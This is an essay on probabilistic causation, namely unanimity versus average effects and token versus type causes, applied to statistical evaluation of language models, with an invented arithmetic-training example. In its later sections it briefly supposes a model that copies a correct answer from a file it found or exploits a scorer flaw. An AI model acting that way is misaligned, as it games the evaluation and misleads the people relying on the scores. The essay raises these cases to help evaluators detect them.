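Cartwright thought that a cause could not raise the probability of its effect in some situations but not in others. When a supposed cause fails to raise the probability, either it is correlated with other causes, and holding them fixed removes the correlation, or it is interacting with something. Swallowing an acid poison can kill, and so can swallowing an alkali, but swallowing both may do no harm. Cartwright would say that acid without alkali causes death, as does alkali without acid, but that the two together do not. Each of these narrower claims can satisfy her rule.

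In the invented table, the effect of the training depends on the word limit. The claim that training causes success is false by Cartwright's rule, but the claim that it does so when there is no word limit is true, since it holds in A and B.

Cartwright requires the other factor in an interaction to be a cause in its own right, by the same rule. Without this requirement, anyone could defend a failed causal claim by announcing an interaction and leaving out the bad cases. The absence of a word limit meets the requirement because it raises success for both models on both kinds of problem. The untrained model's success rises from 0.40 to 0.60 on problems with few steps and from 0.35 to 0.50 on problems with many, while the trained model's rises from 0.40 to 0.90 and from 0.20 to 0.80. An evaluator who attributed the bad results to the day of the week would be unlikely to have this kind of support.

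Very easy items are also a problem. If the untrained model already solves an item every time, no training can make success more likely, and under a strict reading of the rule that one context would refute the claim. Cartwright therefore amended her rule to exempt contexts in which the effect is certain with or without the cause, as long as this isn't true of every context. The amendment doesn't cover a ceiling below 100%. If faulty scoring software rejects one correct answer in ten, a model that already calculates perfectly will stay at 90% whatever the training adds. Cartwright admits that her account has no natural way to deal with such limits. The amended rule also doesn't exempt an item with a wrong answer in the key, on which both versions of the model always score zero. Under Skyrms's rule, none of these cases would refute the claim.

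Exceptions of this kind don't arise only in badly made tests. Twardy and Korb (2004) point out in *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation* that almost any cause can't work in some group, if only because something else intervenes first. Under the strict rule, a firing squad doesn't cause death, because the prisoner might be about to have a fatal heart attack.

### The rare gene

Dupré's best-known objection is a counterexample to Skyrms's rule as well. Suppose a very rare gene makes smoking lower its carriers' risk of lung cancer. Smoking would then reduce the probability of lung cancer in one background context, so it wouldn't be a cause of lung cancer, even if it multiplied most people's risk many times over. Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion. Dupré (1990) adds in *Probabilistic Causality* that we probably could never rule out such a minority. If contextual unanimity is correct,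 the tobacco industry's defenders were right, and we still have no good reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer.

Eells answered that Dupré had left out the population. Smoking is a positive cause of lung cancer among people without the gene, a negative cause among people with it, and a mixed cause among everybody. These three statements are more informative than saying only that smoking causes lung cancer. Eells called the alternative, the average effect, "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, reports a common explanation for this view, that Eells was looking for causal laws, which shouldn't depend on how common a background condition is.

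He also gave a hypothetical counterexample in which smoking makes heart attacks less likely among people who exercise and more likely among people who don't. By Dupré's rule, whether smoking causes or prevents heart attacks then depends on how many people exercise. Similarly, the invented training helps on average with the original mix of problems but does harm with the text-message service's mix.

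Dupré accepts this consequence and doesn't find it strange. If human biochemistry had been different, smoking might have protected the heart, and he sees no reason why people's habits should matter any less than their biochemistry. Discovering a group in which the effect is reversed may be very useful, but he thinks it adds to what we knew about the larger population rather than refuting it.

Dupré then uses the appeal to populations against Eells. To know which population a unanimous claim covers, we would have to identify every factor that affects the outcome. If there are *n* such factors, each present or absent, there are 2ⁿ contexts to check. Dupré thinks that 31 factors could easily affect the chance of a heart attack. That makes about two billion contexts, so many would contain one person or nobody. If empty contexts don't count, the birth of one baby with a unique constitution might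 make it false that smoking causes lung cancer.

The problem arises with fewer conditions in evaluations, because suites are much smaller than the human population. Eight conditions with two settings each make 256 contexts, which is more than the 200 word problems in the invented suite. An evaluator can run the same problem in several harnesses, but some conditions, such as the number of steps, are fixed by the problem.

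Dupré also finds it arbitrary to require the same direction of effect in every context while ignoring differences in strength. Twardy and Korb agree, but conclude that the standard should be stricter. If a treatment improves survival by 300% in one kind of cancer patient and by 5% in another, it is misleading to say only that it helps both. They want causal claims to be relative to a context so uniform that no further fact known beforehand would change the probability of the effect. On this view, a general claim that smoking causes cancer is acceptable if smoking makes the required difference in at least one such context. This is a weak standard for general claims about training, since most kinds of training will help a model with something.

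Dupré's view fits ordinary speech better than Eells's. As Weinberger notes, we say that striking a match lights it, although striking does nothing without oxygen. Eells could divide the cases into matches with oxygen and matches without, and get unanimity in each group. But he could do this for any cause that has exceptions, adjusting the populations until his rule holds. Weinberger thinks this is worth doing for its own sake only if we already believe that a cause must have a single direction within a population. Dividing the cases is still helpful when the dividing factor matters to someone, as the word limit would to the text-message service.

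### Whether the dispute is only about a word

Christopher Hitchcock, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on probabilistic causation, thinks that Eells and Dupré are mainly arguing about how best to use the word "cause". They seem to agree about which factors make a difference to lung cancer, and in which people, but disagree about which pattern of differences should be called causation. In favour of this reading, the encyclopedia's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* mentions that Eells later used the same weighted difference as Dupré, under the name "average degree of causal significance". Likewise, two people who accept every number in the table of contexts A to D can disagree only about what to call the result.

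Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, makes a broader case for this attitude, arguing that philosophers have wasted effort looking for *the* causal relation when there are several, each useful for a different purpose. Weinberger explains that the question now seems less urgent because researchers often represent causes with graphical models, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow means only that one variable affects another. Researchers work out afterwards whether the effect is positive or negative, and how large it is, in whichever population interests them, so they don't need to reserve the word "cause" for one pattern.

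But Dupré says his most basic disagreement with Eells is about what the world is like. The unanimity requirement depends on there being a complete list of relevant factors, and therefore a finest division into contexts, within which a cause has a settled tendency. Dupré sees no reason to believe this, since the factors may go on indefinitely. If they do, context A in the table might divide again by the wording of the problem, and each half might divide by something else. At any stage, the training could turn out to be harmful in some smaller context.

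Hitchcock is right about the finished table, but evaluators usually have to decide what to claim from incomplete results, and the rules require different evidence. A representative sample of problems is enough to estimate the average effect, even if the evaluator can't list the other causes of success. It can't establish unanimity, because the sample may include few or no problems from a harmful context. When a developer announces that training improved a model's arithmetic, it matters which claim is meant, because the tests could usually support only a claim about the average effect.

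### Which rule suits which claim about a model

None of these rules sets a minimum success rate. Training that raised a model's success rate on arithmetic problems from 1% to 2% in every context would satisfy Cartwright's rule, even though the model would still get 98% of them wrong. The rules are relevant to claims about why a model succeeds or what a skill adds.

For someone deciding whether to use a model, the right measure is the average effect over their own cases. Cartwright herself uses an average this way in the paper that sets out the strict rule, where she separates the question of what causes what from the question of which strategies are effective. Her example is a letter in which an insurance company for college teachers noted that its policyholders live longer than other companies' customers, but conceded that buying a policy wouldn't lengthen anyone's life. On her account,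 which uses a formula of the same form as Dupré's, a strategy is effective if it raises the probability of the goal on average over the contexts still possible in the situation.

Restricting the average to possible contexts can reverse the result. Suppose a school's electronic form has a fifty-word limit that the school can't remove, so only contexts C and D are possible. If they keep their relative shares of three to one, the average effect of training is −3.75 percentage points. The school should prefer the untrained version, even though training adds more than 23 percentage points across the original mix of cases.

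A developer replacing an old model with a new one may want to promise existing customers that none of them will be worse off. Skyrms's rule fits this promise, since it allows contexts with no improvement but none with a loss. The promise would be false in the original table because there is a loss in context D, which covers 5% of cases. An engineer trying to repair the new model would learn more from Eells's classes, which show that the harm occurs in long problems with a word limit.

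The average across contexts is a poor guide when people choose the context deliberately. Suppose safety training makes a model less likely to give dangerous instructions in response to nearly every prompt, but more likely to do so in response to one unusual prompt. The exception would hardly matter if users typed prompts at random, but once malicious users have found the prompt and shared it, it may be used often. The evaluator should then weight prompts by how often people looking for weaknesses are expected to use them, or report the exception separately.

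Claims about a capacity are different, because they are meant to hold whatever the mix of cases. A failure can therefore seemingly defeat such a claim however rare its context is. The conditions in which Clever Hans failed never came up at his shows, so an average over the shows would have given them no weight. Yet his failures in those conditions refuted the claim that he could calculate, because they revealed what had been producing the right answers.

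Other exceptions do no such damage. Anyone can create a strange context for a language model by typing it. Suppose a user tells the model to give a wrong number if it can work out the correct answer. A model with good arithmetic will score worse than one that has to guess, so arithmetic skill fails both Cartwright's rule and Skyrms's over all possible prompts. This is a poor reason to deny that the model has the skill, since it needs the skill to avoid the right answer. The sensible response is to add a condition to the claim, for example that the skill raises success when the model is asked for the correct answer.

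Whether an exception defeats a claim about a capacity depends on what explains the exception. If a known factor reverses or blocks the effect, the evaluator can state the claim more narrowly, as Cartwright does with the poisons. If the exception shows that something other than the supposed capacity produced the earlier successes, the evaluator should drop the claim, however rare the exception is. If the exception is unexplained, it remains unclear whether it defeats the claim.

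### Why unanimity is not proof of a capacity

A stable capacity, in Cartwright's sense, always makes the same contribution, so its effect has the same direction in every background context. In her example, a magnet lifts a pin against gravity. Without gravity, the same magnet would lift the pin faster, so gravity still has a downward effect even when the pin rises. This inference requires that the other causes stay fixed and that the outcome can change, which it cannot on an item the model always solves.

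The reverse inference fails. Suppose an evaluator tests the trained model only in contexts A and B because the harness has no word limit. The training adds 30 percentage points in both, but these matching gains don't reveal the harm in context D. Adding a thousand more problems to the suite wouldn't reveal it either if none of them had a word limit.

The training could raise success in every existing context without making any single stable contribution. It might help with short problems because its data included many of the answers, and with long ones because it taught the model to keep track of its steps. The first gain would disappear on new problems. Cartwright states explicitly that when a factor has produced a result somewhere, this doesn't show that it has a stable tendency to produce it. To establish a stable contribution, the evaluator would also need evidence about how the training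 works.

An exception can hide a capacity when another effect outweighs it. Weinberger describes a much-discussed example in which birth control pills raise the risk of blood clots through a chemical they produce, but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. The training in the invented table likewise both improves calculation and lengthens answers. In context D the longer answers do more harm than the better calculation does good, so the training lowers the score overall, though the improvement in calculation may still be making its usual contribution. To check, an evaluator could tell both versions of the model to give a single number with no working in the answer, and let them work the problem out beforehand in a separate space that the word limit doesn't cover. If the trained version then did better on the problems in D, the long answers would explain its original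 low score there.

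## Estimating differences between subpopulations

The success rates in contexts A to D were true probabilities, which an evaluator never sees. Observed rates come from a limited number of items, so they can differ between subpopulations even when the true rates are equal. Training may seem to do harm in a context only because the sample was unlucky. The rules for judging a pattern of effects apply to the true effects, so the evaluator has to estimate those first.

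### Twenty topics with thirty problems each

Suppose an evaluator compares the arithmetic model before and after training on 20 topics, such as money, distances and ages. Each version attempts 30 problems on every topic, once each, and the two versions get different problems. Suppose also that the training has the same effect everywhere, raising the true success rate from 45% to 55%. (These numbers are invented, like all those about the 20 topics below.)

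The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each measured on *n* separate items, it is

s = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With rates of 55% and 45% and 30 items per subpopulation, *s* is about 13 percentage points, more than the 10-point difference the evaluator is looking for.

A single topic will show a gain about 78% of the time. The chance that all 20 topics will show a gain is 0.78²⁰, or about 0.7%. On average, about four topics will seem to be exceptions even though the training helps with all of them. Typically, the worst topic will show a loss of about 14 points and the best a gain of about 34. An evaluator who applied Cartwright's strict rule directly to these results would almost always reject a true claim.

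The 0.7% is approximate. It relies on the bell-shaped normal distribution and ignores exact ties, and ties would make 20 gains out of 20 even rarer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) warns against using this approximation to calculate error margins for small samples, and 30 items is very small. The items may also be related. If the 30 money problems came from six shop scenes with five questions each, a model that misread one scene might fail all five. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a term that accounts for such clusters in the standard error.

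The average effect is much easier to estimate. Over all 20 topics, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the evaluator can be confident that training helps on average while knowing little about its effect on any one topic.

A common test for a single topic divides the observed difference by its standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives 1.96, in either direction, as the conventional threshold. When there is no true difference, the result passes this threshold by chance 5% of the time. Here, a topic would need a difference of about 25 points to pass. If training lowered the true success rate on one topic by 10 points, the test would detect the drop only about 12% of the time.

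Running 20 such tests also produces false alarms. If training made no difference on any topic, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one of them passed the significance threshold. The evaluator can compensate by setting the threshold for each topic at 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 20, but then a difference has to reach about 39 points to pass.

It is often better to test whether the 20 results vary more than chance would make them vary. One measure is

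Q = Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / s²

where dᵢ is the observed difference on topic *i* and d̄ is the average over all topics. If the true effect is the same everywhere, *Q* averages 19 and exceeds 30 only about 5% of the time. This avoids 20 separate tests, but it can easily miss real variation. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 10 points, *Q* would exceed 30 in slightly under half of such evaluations. A low *Q* therefore doesn't establish that the effect is uniform.

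### Testing both models on the same items

The evaluator can do better without writing any new problems by giving both versions the same 30 on each topic. If one version happens to get a hard set, so does the other, and much of the bad luck cancels out. The standard error becomes

s² = s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B

Here s_A and s_B are the standard errors of the two versions' scores, and *r* is the correlation between their results on individual items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) considers a correlation of 0.5, which in the example would lower the standard error for a topic from 13 points to 9. The chance of seeing a gain on all 20 topics would rise from 0.7% to only about 5%. For a 50% chance, the evaluator would need about 165 problems per topic for each version if the versions were tested on different problems, or a little over 80 if they were tested on the same ones.

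Pairing helps more when the same items tend to be hard in both sets of results. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured this benefit for tests that compare accuracy on original and altered images. Pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% when the alterations were digital corruptions. In an extreme condition, where correctness on the altered images hardly varied, the reduction was less than 10%.

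Two published averages are not enough to make this correction, because calculating the correlation requires each model's result on each item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* therefore recommends that technical reports include differences between pairs of models, with their standard errors and correlations.

### Partial pooling

Suppose the trained version does 5 points worse than the untrained one on problems about ages, while the average over all topics is a gain of 10. The evaluator could report the loss of 5, which is a very noisy estimate, or assume that ages are like everything else and report the gain of 10. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

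estimate = w × (group's result) + (1 − w) × (overall mean)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups, and *s* is the standard error of the group's result. If the groups really differ a lot, or the group has many items, *w* is close to 1 and the group's own result dominates. If the groups are alike or the result is noisy, the estimate moves towards the overall mean.

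The evaluator has to estimate τ from the results. The observed variance between groups is roughly the true variance plus the chance variance. If the observed differences have a standard deviation of 16.4 points and *s* is 13, τ is the square root of 16.4² − 13², or about 10. This estimate is rough because there are only 20 topics. *w* is then 100/269, or 0.37, and the estimate for ages is 0.37 × (−5) + 0.63 × 10, or about +4.

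With more problems about ages and the same observed loss of 5 points, the estimate would change:

| Problems per version | Standard error | Weight on the topic's own result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 points | 0.37 | +4 |
| 100 | 7 points | 0.67 | 0 |
| 300 | 4 points | 0.86 | −3 |

This matters for benchmarks with groups of unequal size. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds that the number of items varies widely across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark. The raw scores in different subjects are also highly correlated across models, which is a reason to use a model's scores in one subject when estimating its performance in another.

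If the assumptions are right, pooling in the invented example reduces the typical error for a topic from 13 points to about 8. Clinical researchers have a similar problem when they ask whether a drug works in particular groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) lists imprecise estimates and over-interpretation of extreme results among the difficulties, and cites simulations in which shrinkage methods had substantially lower error. Some AI evaluations also use partial pooling, for example across the five tasks in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

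But pooling can hide a real exception. Suppose training truly lowers success on ages by 10 points, with the overall mean and τ as before. The raw result would show a loss 78% of the time, but the pooled estimate would show one only about 30% of the time and would average roughly +3. The formula treats the true effects as scattered around a common mean, so it attributes much of an unusual result to chance. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) states that pooling is most likely to help when a group's own result is noisy and the common centre is close to that group's true value. A real exception does not meet the second condition, because its true value is far from the centre.

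The evaluator should therefore report the uncertainty with the pooled estimate. For problems about ages, the +4 has a 95% range of about −11 to +20, so the effect could well be harmful. It also helps to pool only groups that there is some reason to think are similar. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this by sharing information between subdomains of the same domain but not across domains. If the evaluator already suspects that a fifty-word limit reverses the effect of training, problems with the limit should have their own average.

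Stopping a test early carries a similar risk. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) combines partial pooling with a rule that lets evaluators stop testing a model on a task once the estimate of its overall performance is precise enough. This saves money if only the average matters, but an evaluator looking for a rare exception may need the skipped items.

### Groups chosen after the results are seen

In the original example, where training adds 10 points on every topic, the worst topic typically shows a loss of about 14 points. If an evaluator picks out that topic and reports its loss, the figure mostly reflects the bad luck that made it the worst. On new problems from that topic, the expected result is still a gain of 10 points.

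Searching for new ways to divide the items makes this worse. Suppose an evaluator labels every problem with ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it mentions money or contains a fraction. Single features and pairs of features define 200 overlapping groups. If training made no difference anywhere, about ten of these groups would pass the 5% threshold. The evaluator could probably think of an explanation for several of them, but the features that define them may be irrelevant, like roller skating in Cartwright's Berkeley example.

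The simplest protection is to name the groups before running the test. But some real exceptions will be unexpected, and an evaluator shouldn't ignore them for that reason. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) discusses checking them by dividing each item's repeated runs into two halves, using one half to select the items that seem to have worsened most and the other to estimate how much they worsened. This removes the exaggeration that comes from selecting and measuring on the same runs. However, the estimate applies only to the selected items, and because the selection is noisy, these may not be the items that truly worsened most.

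Splitting the runs also keeps the same items in both halves. If a model failed the 30 problems about ages because two thirds of them had confusing wording, it would probably fail them again in the second half of the runs. Supporting a claim about age problems in general requires testing the model on new problems about ages.

### Uneven performance on real benchmarks

Some differences between groups are too large and consistent to blame on small samples. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 models to 14,042 MMLU questions. The overall ranking followed accuracy on the non-STEM questions (those outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics) more closely than accuracy on the STEM ones. Someone who chose the 50 models with the best overall scores for a job that needed reasoning would miss roughly 22% of the models that do best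 on the STEM questions. This happens because the overall score, though accurate, averages over the wrong mix of questions for that job.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, tried to measure this unevenness for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models from five families. For each model, they grouped the questions for which it produced similar probabilities over possible outputs. They then combined the size of each group with the model's accuracy in it:

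pᵢ is proportional to wᵢ × exp[−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²]

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

wᵢ is group *i*'s share of the questions, aᵢ is the model's accuracy in it, and μ is the overall accuracy. *b* sets the scale for judging gaps and depends on how far the groups typically are from their median. *k* is the number of groups. The result, which they call HARMONY, runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meant to indicate balanced coverage and even performance.

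They found that ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was dominated by biology, so a model could do well overall while being weak in physics or geography. They also removed questions that were very similar to others, cutting more from the less harmonious benchmarks. Accuracy stayed about the same on the harmonious benchmarks but shifted significantly on the others. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models tended to be less even, while in Gemma and OLMo they were more even. With longer training, two OLMo models became less even at first and then more even, though their overall accuracy barely rose.

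The study gives good evidence that the composition of some benchmarks affects their scores, but HARMONY is hard to interpret. The invented suite from earlier, with 160 short problems at 95% accuracy and 40 long ones at 40%, has a HARMONY of 0.39. If the model were equally accurate on both kinds, HARMONY would still be only 0.72, because one group is four times the size of the other. But two groups of equal size always get a perfect 1, even with accuracies of 90% and 50%, because both are equally far from the average. A list of group sizes and accuracies would be clearer.

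The grouping also depends on the model's own probabilities, which determine its answers too, so the groups aren't independent of the results. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the method on artificial benchmarks with known divisions, and its estimates correlated strongly with the true values. The groups can differ from one model to the next, so they are unsuitable for showing that one model beats another in every group.

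### Patterns in individual items

Another approach uses the results of many models to work out which items belong together. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from a non-profit research institute, analysed 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. It extends item response theory by giving each model several abilities instead of one. In the usual form of such a model, the probability of success on item *i* is

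P(success) = σ(aᵢ · θ − bᵢ)

θ is a list of the model's abilities, aᵢ says how much the item depends on each of them, and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

Ai2 gave BenchMIRT no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. BenchMIRT found two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared whenever Ai2 repeated the analysis. Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose. One exception was BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark. Its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. A low score on BBQ may therefore mean that a model misinterpreted who did what in the question.

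Some benchmarks were mixed. HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, mostly followed the safety dimension, but its copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, followed it much less closely. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found a similar division in a different pool of models. Scores on the other kinds of harm often correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.85, but copyright scores correlated with them at only 0.34 to 0.64. Two separate analyses that single out the same questions are better evidence of a real subpopulation than either would be alone.

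Patterns among items can also be noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Discovery* points out that even random data will seem to contain a leading dimension. It recommends comparing the strength of each dimension with those found in random tables of the same size, and reporting separate scores if more than one dimension is stronger than its random equivalent.

Ai2 tested its method, BenchMIRT, by using it to predict held-out answers. It correctly predicted whether a model would succeed on a question 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on the benchmark. This shows that the item-level estimates are informative, but some of the gain may have come from accounting for how hard each question is for all models, which the simpler method ignored, rather than from separating safety and reasoning. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models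 on randomly chosen unseen questions.

Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks might produce different dimensions and that the newest models in its data date from March 2025. The estimates for individual questions may also be unreliable. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions with known true values. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable results about items and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. BenchMIRT used 100 models and 34,000 questions, so its broad division is more trustworthy than its estimate for any one question.

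### The same answers under different assumptions

A larger sample doesn't determine what a difference between groups means. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, including spotting sarcasm, finding rhymes and recommending films. They used 20 phrasings of each question and analysed the answers under four theories of capability. One theory averages the scores, another estimates ability by giving more credit for hard questions, and the other two estimate separate skills, such as social reasoning.

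Average accuracy and estimated ability mostly ranked the models in the same order, but they could differ on a model's strengths. One Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier.

The results differed more sharply between the two theories of skills. Several models were poor at recommending films. Under one theory, only a lack of social reasoning could explain this, so the models scored low on that skill. Under the other, a lack of world knowledge could also explain it, and the same answers produced much higher scores for social reasoning. A finding that a model is weak at social reasoning therefore depends on a decision about which skills recommending films requires.

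Accuracy also depended on phrasing, differing by up to 15 points between a benchmark's original wording and the average over the new phrasings. The direction of the difference varied by model. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording and two other models scored higher. For judgements about causes, two larger models scored below smaller ones from the same family on the original wording but above them on the new phrasings.

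The standard error doesn't include shifts like these. If every rhyming question has the same awkward wording, a difference in how two models handle that wording will look like a difference in how well they rhyme. Jo and Wilson recommend analysing the results under several plausible theories and reporting where the conclusions differ. This is sensible, but for a narrow claim about accuracy on particular kinds of question, it would often be enough to vary the wording and report the groups separately.

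### What an average leaves out

Reporting only an average can also make it impossible for others to look for exceptions later. Reynolds compares three invented tests, each with 100 items scored before and after a change in conditions. The average change is zero in all three. In the first, no item's score changes. In the second, 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20. In the third, no score changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after.

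Reporting the average size of the changes, regardless of direction, would reveal the second case, but it wouldn't distinguish the first from the third, where the same serious failures are present throughout. Someone deciding whether to use the system would need the scores as well as the changes.

Reynolds then checked whether standard calculations could tell such quantities apart, using simulated data with known true values. The same items did badly under both conditions. For the worst tenth of items, the estimated change was 0.0013 (true value 0) and the estimated expected loss was 0.7911 (true value 0.80). Both estimates were close, but the two quantities measure different things, and neither could be worked out from an overall average. Reynolds states that the simulation is not evidence of how often this happens in practice.

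Reynolds does cite one real data set, in which other researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change in the score was 0.0068, but the median of the average item-level change was 0.0678, about ten times as large. The comparisons shared questions and related models, so they aren't independent. The item-level averages also need to be compared with those from repeated runs under unchanged conditions. An item that a model solves half the time, run five times in each condition, will show an average change of about 0.25 by chance.

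In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should release the results for each item, and they have started a public repository called OpenEval. Such data would also help to find faulty items, such as questions that models with higher scores on the rest of the benchmark get wrong more often. But published test questions can leak into training data, and some are dangerous in themselves. Ai2 adds that someone could use item-level estimates to remove the most revealing safety questions and produce a test that an unsafe model would pass. Reynolds suggests secure access or independent auditors where full publication isn't possible. For the invented arithmetic model, a table with the topic, wording, word limit and result of every run would let a text-message service check the long problems itself.

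## From single successes to general claims

Even a complete table of results doesn't show why a particular run succeeded. The arithmetic model may have reached 89 on the baker problem by calculating, by remembering the answer or by luck, and it would score one point in each case. To use a success as evidence of a capability, an evaluator has to work out what produced it and whether the same cause would work again. Philosophers discuss a similar problem as the relation between token causation (particular events) and type causation (kinds of event).

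### One case and the general rule

"Jill's heavy smoking caused her lung cancer" is a token-level claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it implies that Jill smoked heavily and developed lung cancer. Type-level claims don't imply that the events they describe have happened. Hitchcock (1995), in *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall*, uses the example that eating a kilogram of uranium-235 causes death, which is true even though nobody has died that way.

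A single event can cause an outcome that events of its type usually prevent. In Deborah Rosen's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a golfer badly slices a ball, which heads for the rough, hits a tree and drops into the hole. The slice caused a hole-in-one, even though slicing a ball makes one less likely. Not everyone agrees that such events are causes. Beebee's *Do causes raise the chances of effects?* (1998) discusses a version in which a squirrel kicks the ball away from the hole, but the ball hits a branch and drops in. It reports that philosophers seem unable to agree on whether a cause must make its effect more likely.

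A true type-level claim can also fail to explain a particular case. Suppose a man who smoked and worked with asbestos gets lung cancer, and the asbestos caused it. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is still true, but it doesn't explain why he got the disease.

Suppose a model solving the baker problem (14 × 6 + 5) multiplies 14 by 6 and gets 86, then misreads the 5 as a 3 and reaches 89. The wrong multiplication helped produce this correct answer, although such errors usually prevent one. Now suppose arithmetic training raises the model's success rate, but in this run the model copied the answer from a file it found. The claim about training is true but doesn't explain this success.

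### How philosophers connect the two levels

In *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, Sober and Papineau agree that the two levels differ but disagree about how. Sober holds that they are separate concepts and that probabilities alone probably can't define token causation. He compares the squirrel's kick with a gardener spraying a plant with weedkiller. The kick makes the ball less likely to go in and the spray makes the plant less likely to survive, but the ball goes in and the plant survives. The probabilities can be identical in both cases, yet Sober would say that the kick caused the ball to go in, while nobody would say that the spray caused the plant to survive.

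Sober still treats type-level facts as evidence about single cases. According to his Connecting Principle, when an event of type C precedes an event of type E, the larger C's average effect on E, the more support there is for the hypothesis that the first event caused the second. For example, if two infected people arrive in a town and one is much more contagious, it is more plausible that a later patient caught the disease from that person. The investigator should use the average for the narrowest population they know the case belongs to. Sober isn't confident that the principle is correct.

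In the invented table of contexts, training raised success from 60% to 90% on short problems without a word limit, and lowered it from 35% to 20% on long problems with one. The principle therefore supports crediting the training with a success in the first context but not in the second. Even in the first context, most successes might have happened without the training. If training never causes failure in a run that would otherwise have succeeded, it accounts for only 30 of every 90 successes.

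David Papineau thinks a second concept is unnecessary. On his view, a token cause is whatever raised the chance of the effect in the circumstances of that case. If smoking and high cholesterol both raised a man's chance of a heart attack and he had one, both were among its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty for views of this kind. Two gunmen fire at a target, and only one hits it. The other's shot also raised the chance that someone would hit the target, but clearly didn't cause the hit. Similarly, a model's ability to solve a problem may raise the chance that it answers correctly, but that ability didn't cause its success if it submitted an answer it found in a file.

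Ellery Eells separated the two levels of causation more sharply, claiming that "very little (if anything)" about either can be inferred from the other. His theory of token causation, which concerns particular events, looks at how the probability of the effect changes over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it counts the golfer's slice as a cause because the slice sent the ball towards the tree, after which a hole-in-one became more likely. The encyclopedia questions whether these are the most natural probabilities to assign.

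Hitchcock objects that our judgements don't depend on such details. In a story by I. J. Good, Moriarty is about to push a carefully aimed boulder onto Sherlock Holmes, with a 90% chance of killing him. Watson gets there first and pushes it in a random direction, which reduces the chance to 10%, but the boulder kills Holmes anyway. On Eells's theory, whether Watson caused the death could depend on which way the boulder first tipped, but people who say that his push caused it haven't asked about that.

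Hitchcock solves this by naming the alternative to which the push is compared. Watson's push made Holmes's death more likely than no push would have, but less likely than Moriarty's push would have. Both comparisons apply to this push and to similar pushes in general, so the case doesn't require two kinds of causation. A uniformity condition connects the single case to the general claim. It requires that individuals with the same amount of the cause, who are alike in every other relevant factor, have the same probability of the effect. Without this condition, there is no general fact for a type-level claim to describe.

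*Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (Cartwright, 1994) gives causal claims about single events priority over general ones. It holds that the general causal claims of science ascribe "capacities to make things happen, case by case" (quoted in *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*). It therefore matters whether anyone can identify the cause of a single event. *Single Case Causes* (Cartwright, 2015) notes that a strong lobby in evidence-based medicine and policy denies that this can be done reliably, though people seem to do it all the time. Cartwright says elsewhere that although courts make mistakes, nobody suggests they might as well decide guilt by flipping a coin.

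For evaluations, Hitchcock's condition is the most useful of these ideas. Repeated runs of one model on one item in one harness meet it almost automatically, since everything relevant is the same each time. Two different items may differ in ways the evaluator doesn't know about, so generalising from one item to another is much harder than generalising from one run to the next.

### Four questions about a successful run

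An evaluator who wants to build a general claim on a successful run has to answer four questions:

1. Did the model succeed?
2. Did the capability produce the success?
3. Would the success recur on this item?
4. Would it recur on other items of the kind?

Scoring software can accept a wrong answer, so someone may need to check the output itself. If the output is right, the main explanations other than the capability are luck, a memorised answer and a flaw in the scorer that the model exploited. The less likely a success would be under one of these explanations, the more it counts against that explanation. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options, but it would rarely produce 89. A leaked answer would produce 89 nearly every time, so the correct answer is only weak evidence against memorisation. Harding and Sharadin's method of changing the input is a better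 check, because the answer should become 95 when there are 15 bags. It can also help to read the model's working or to use control tasks designed to exclude particular explanations.

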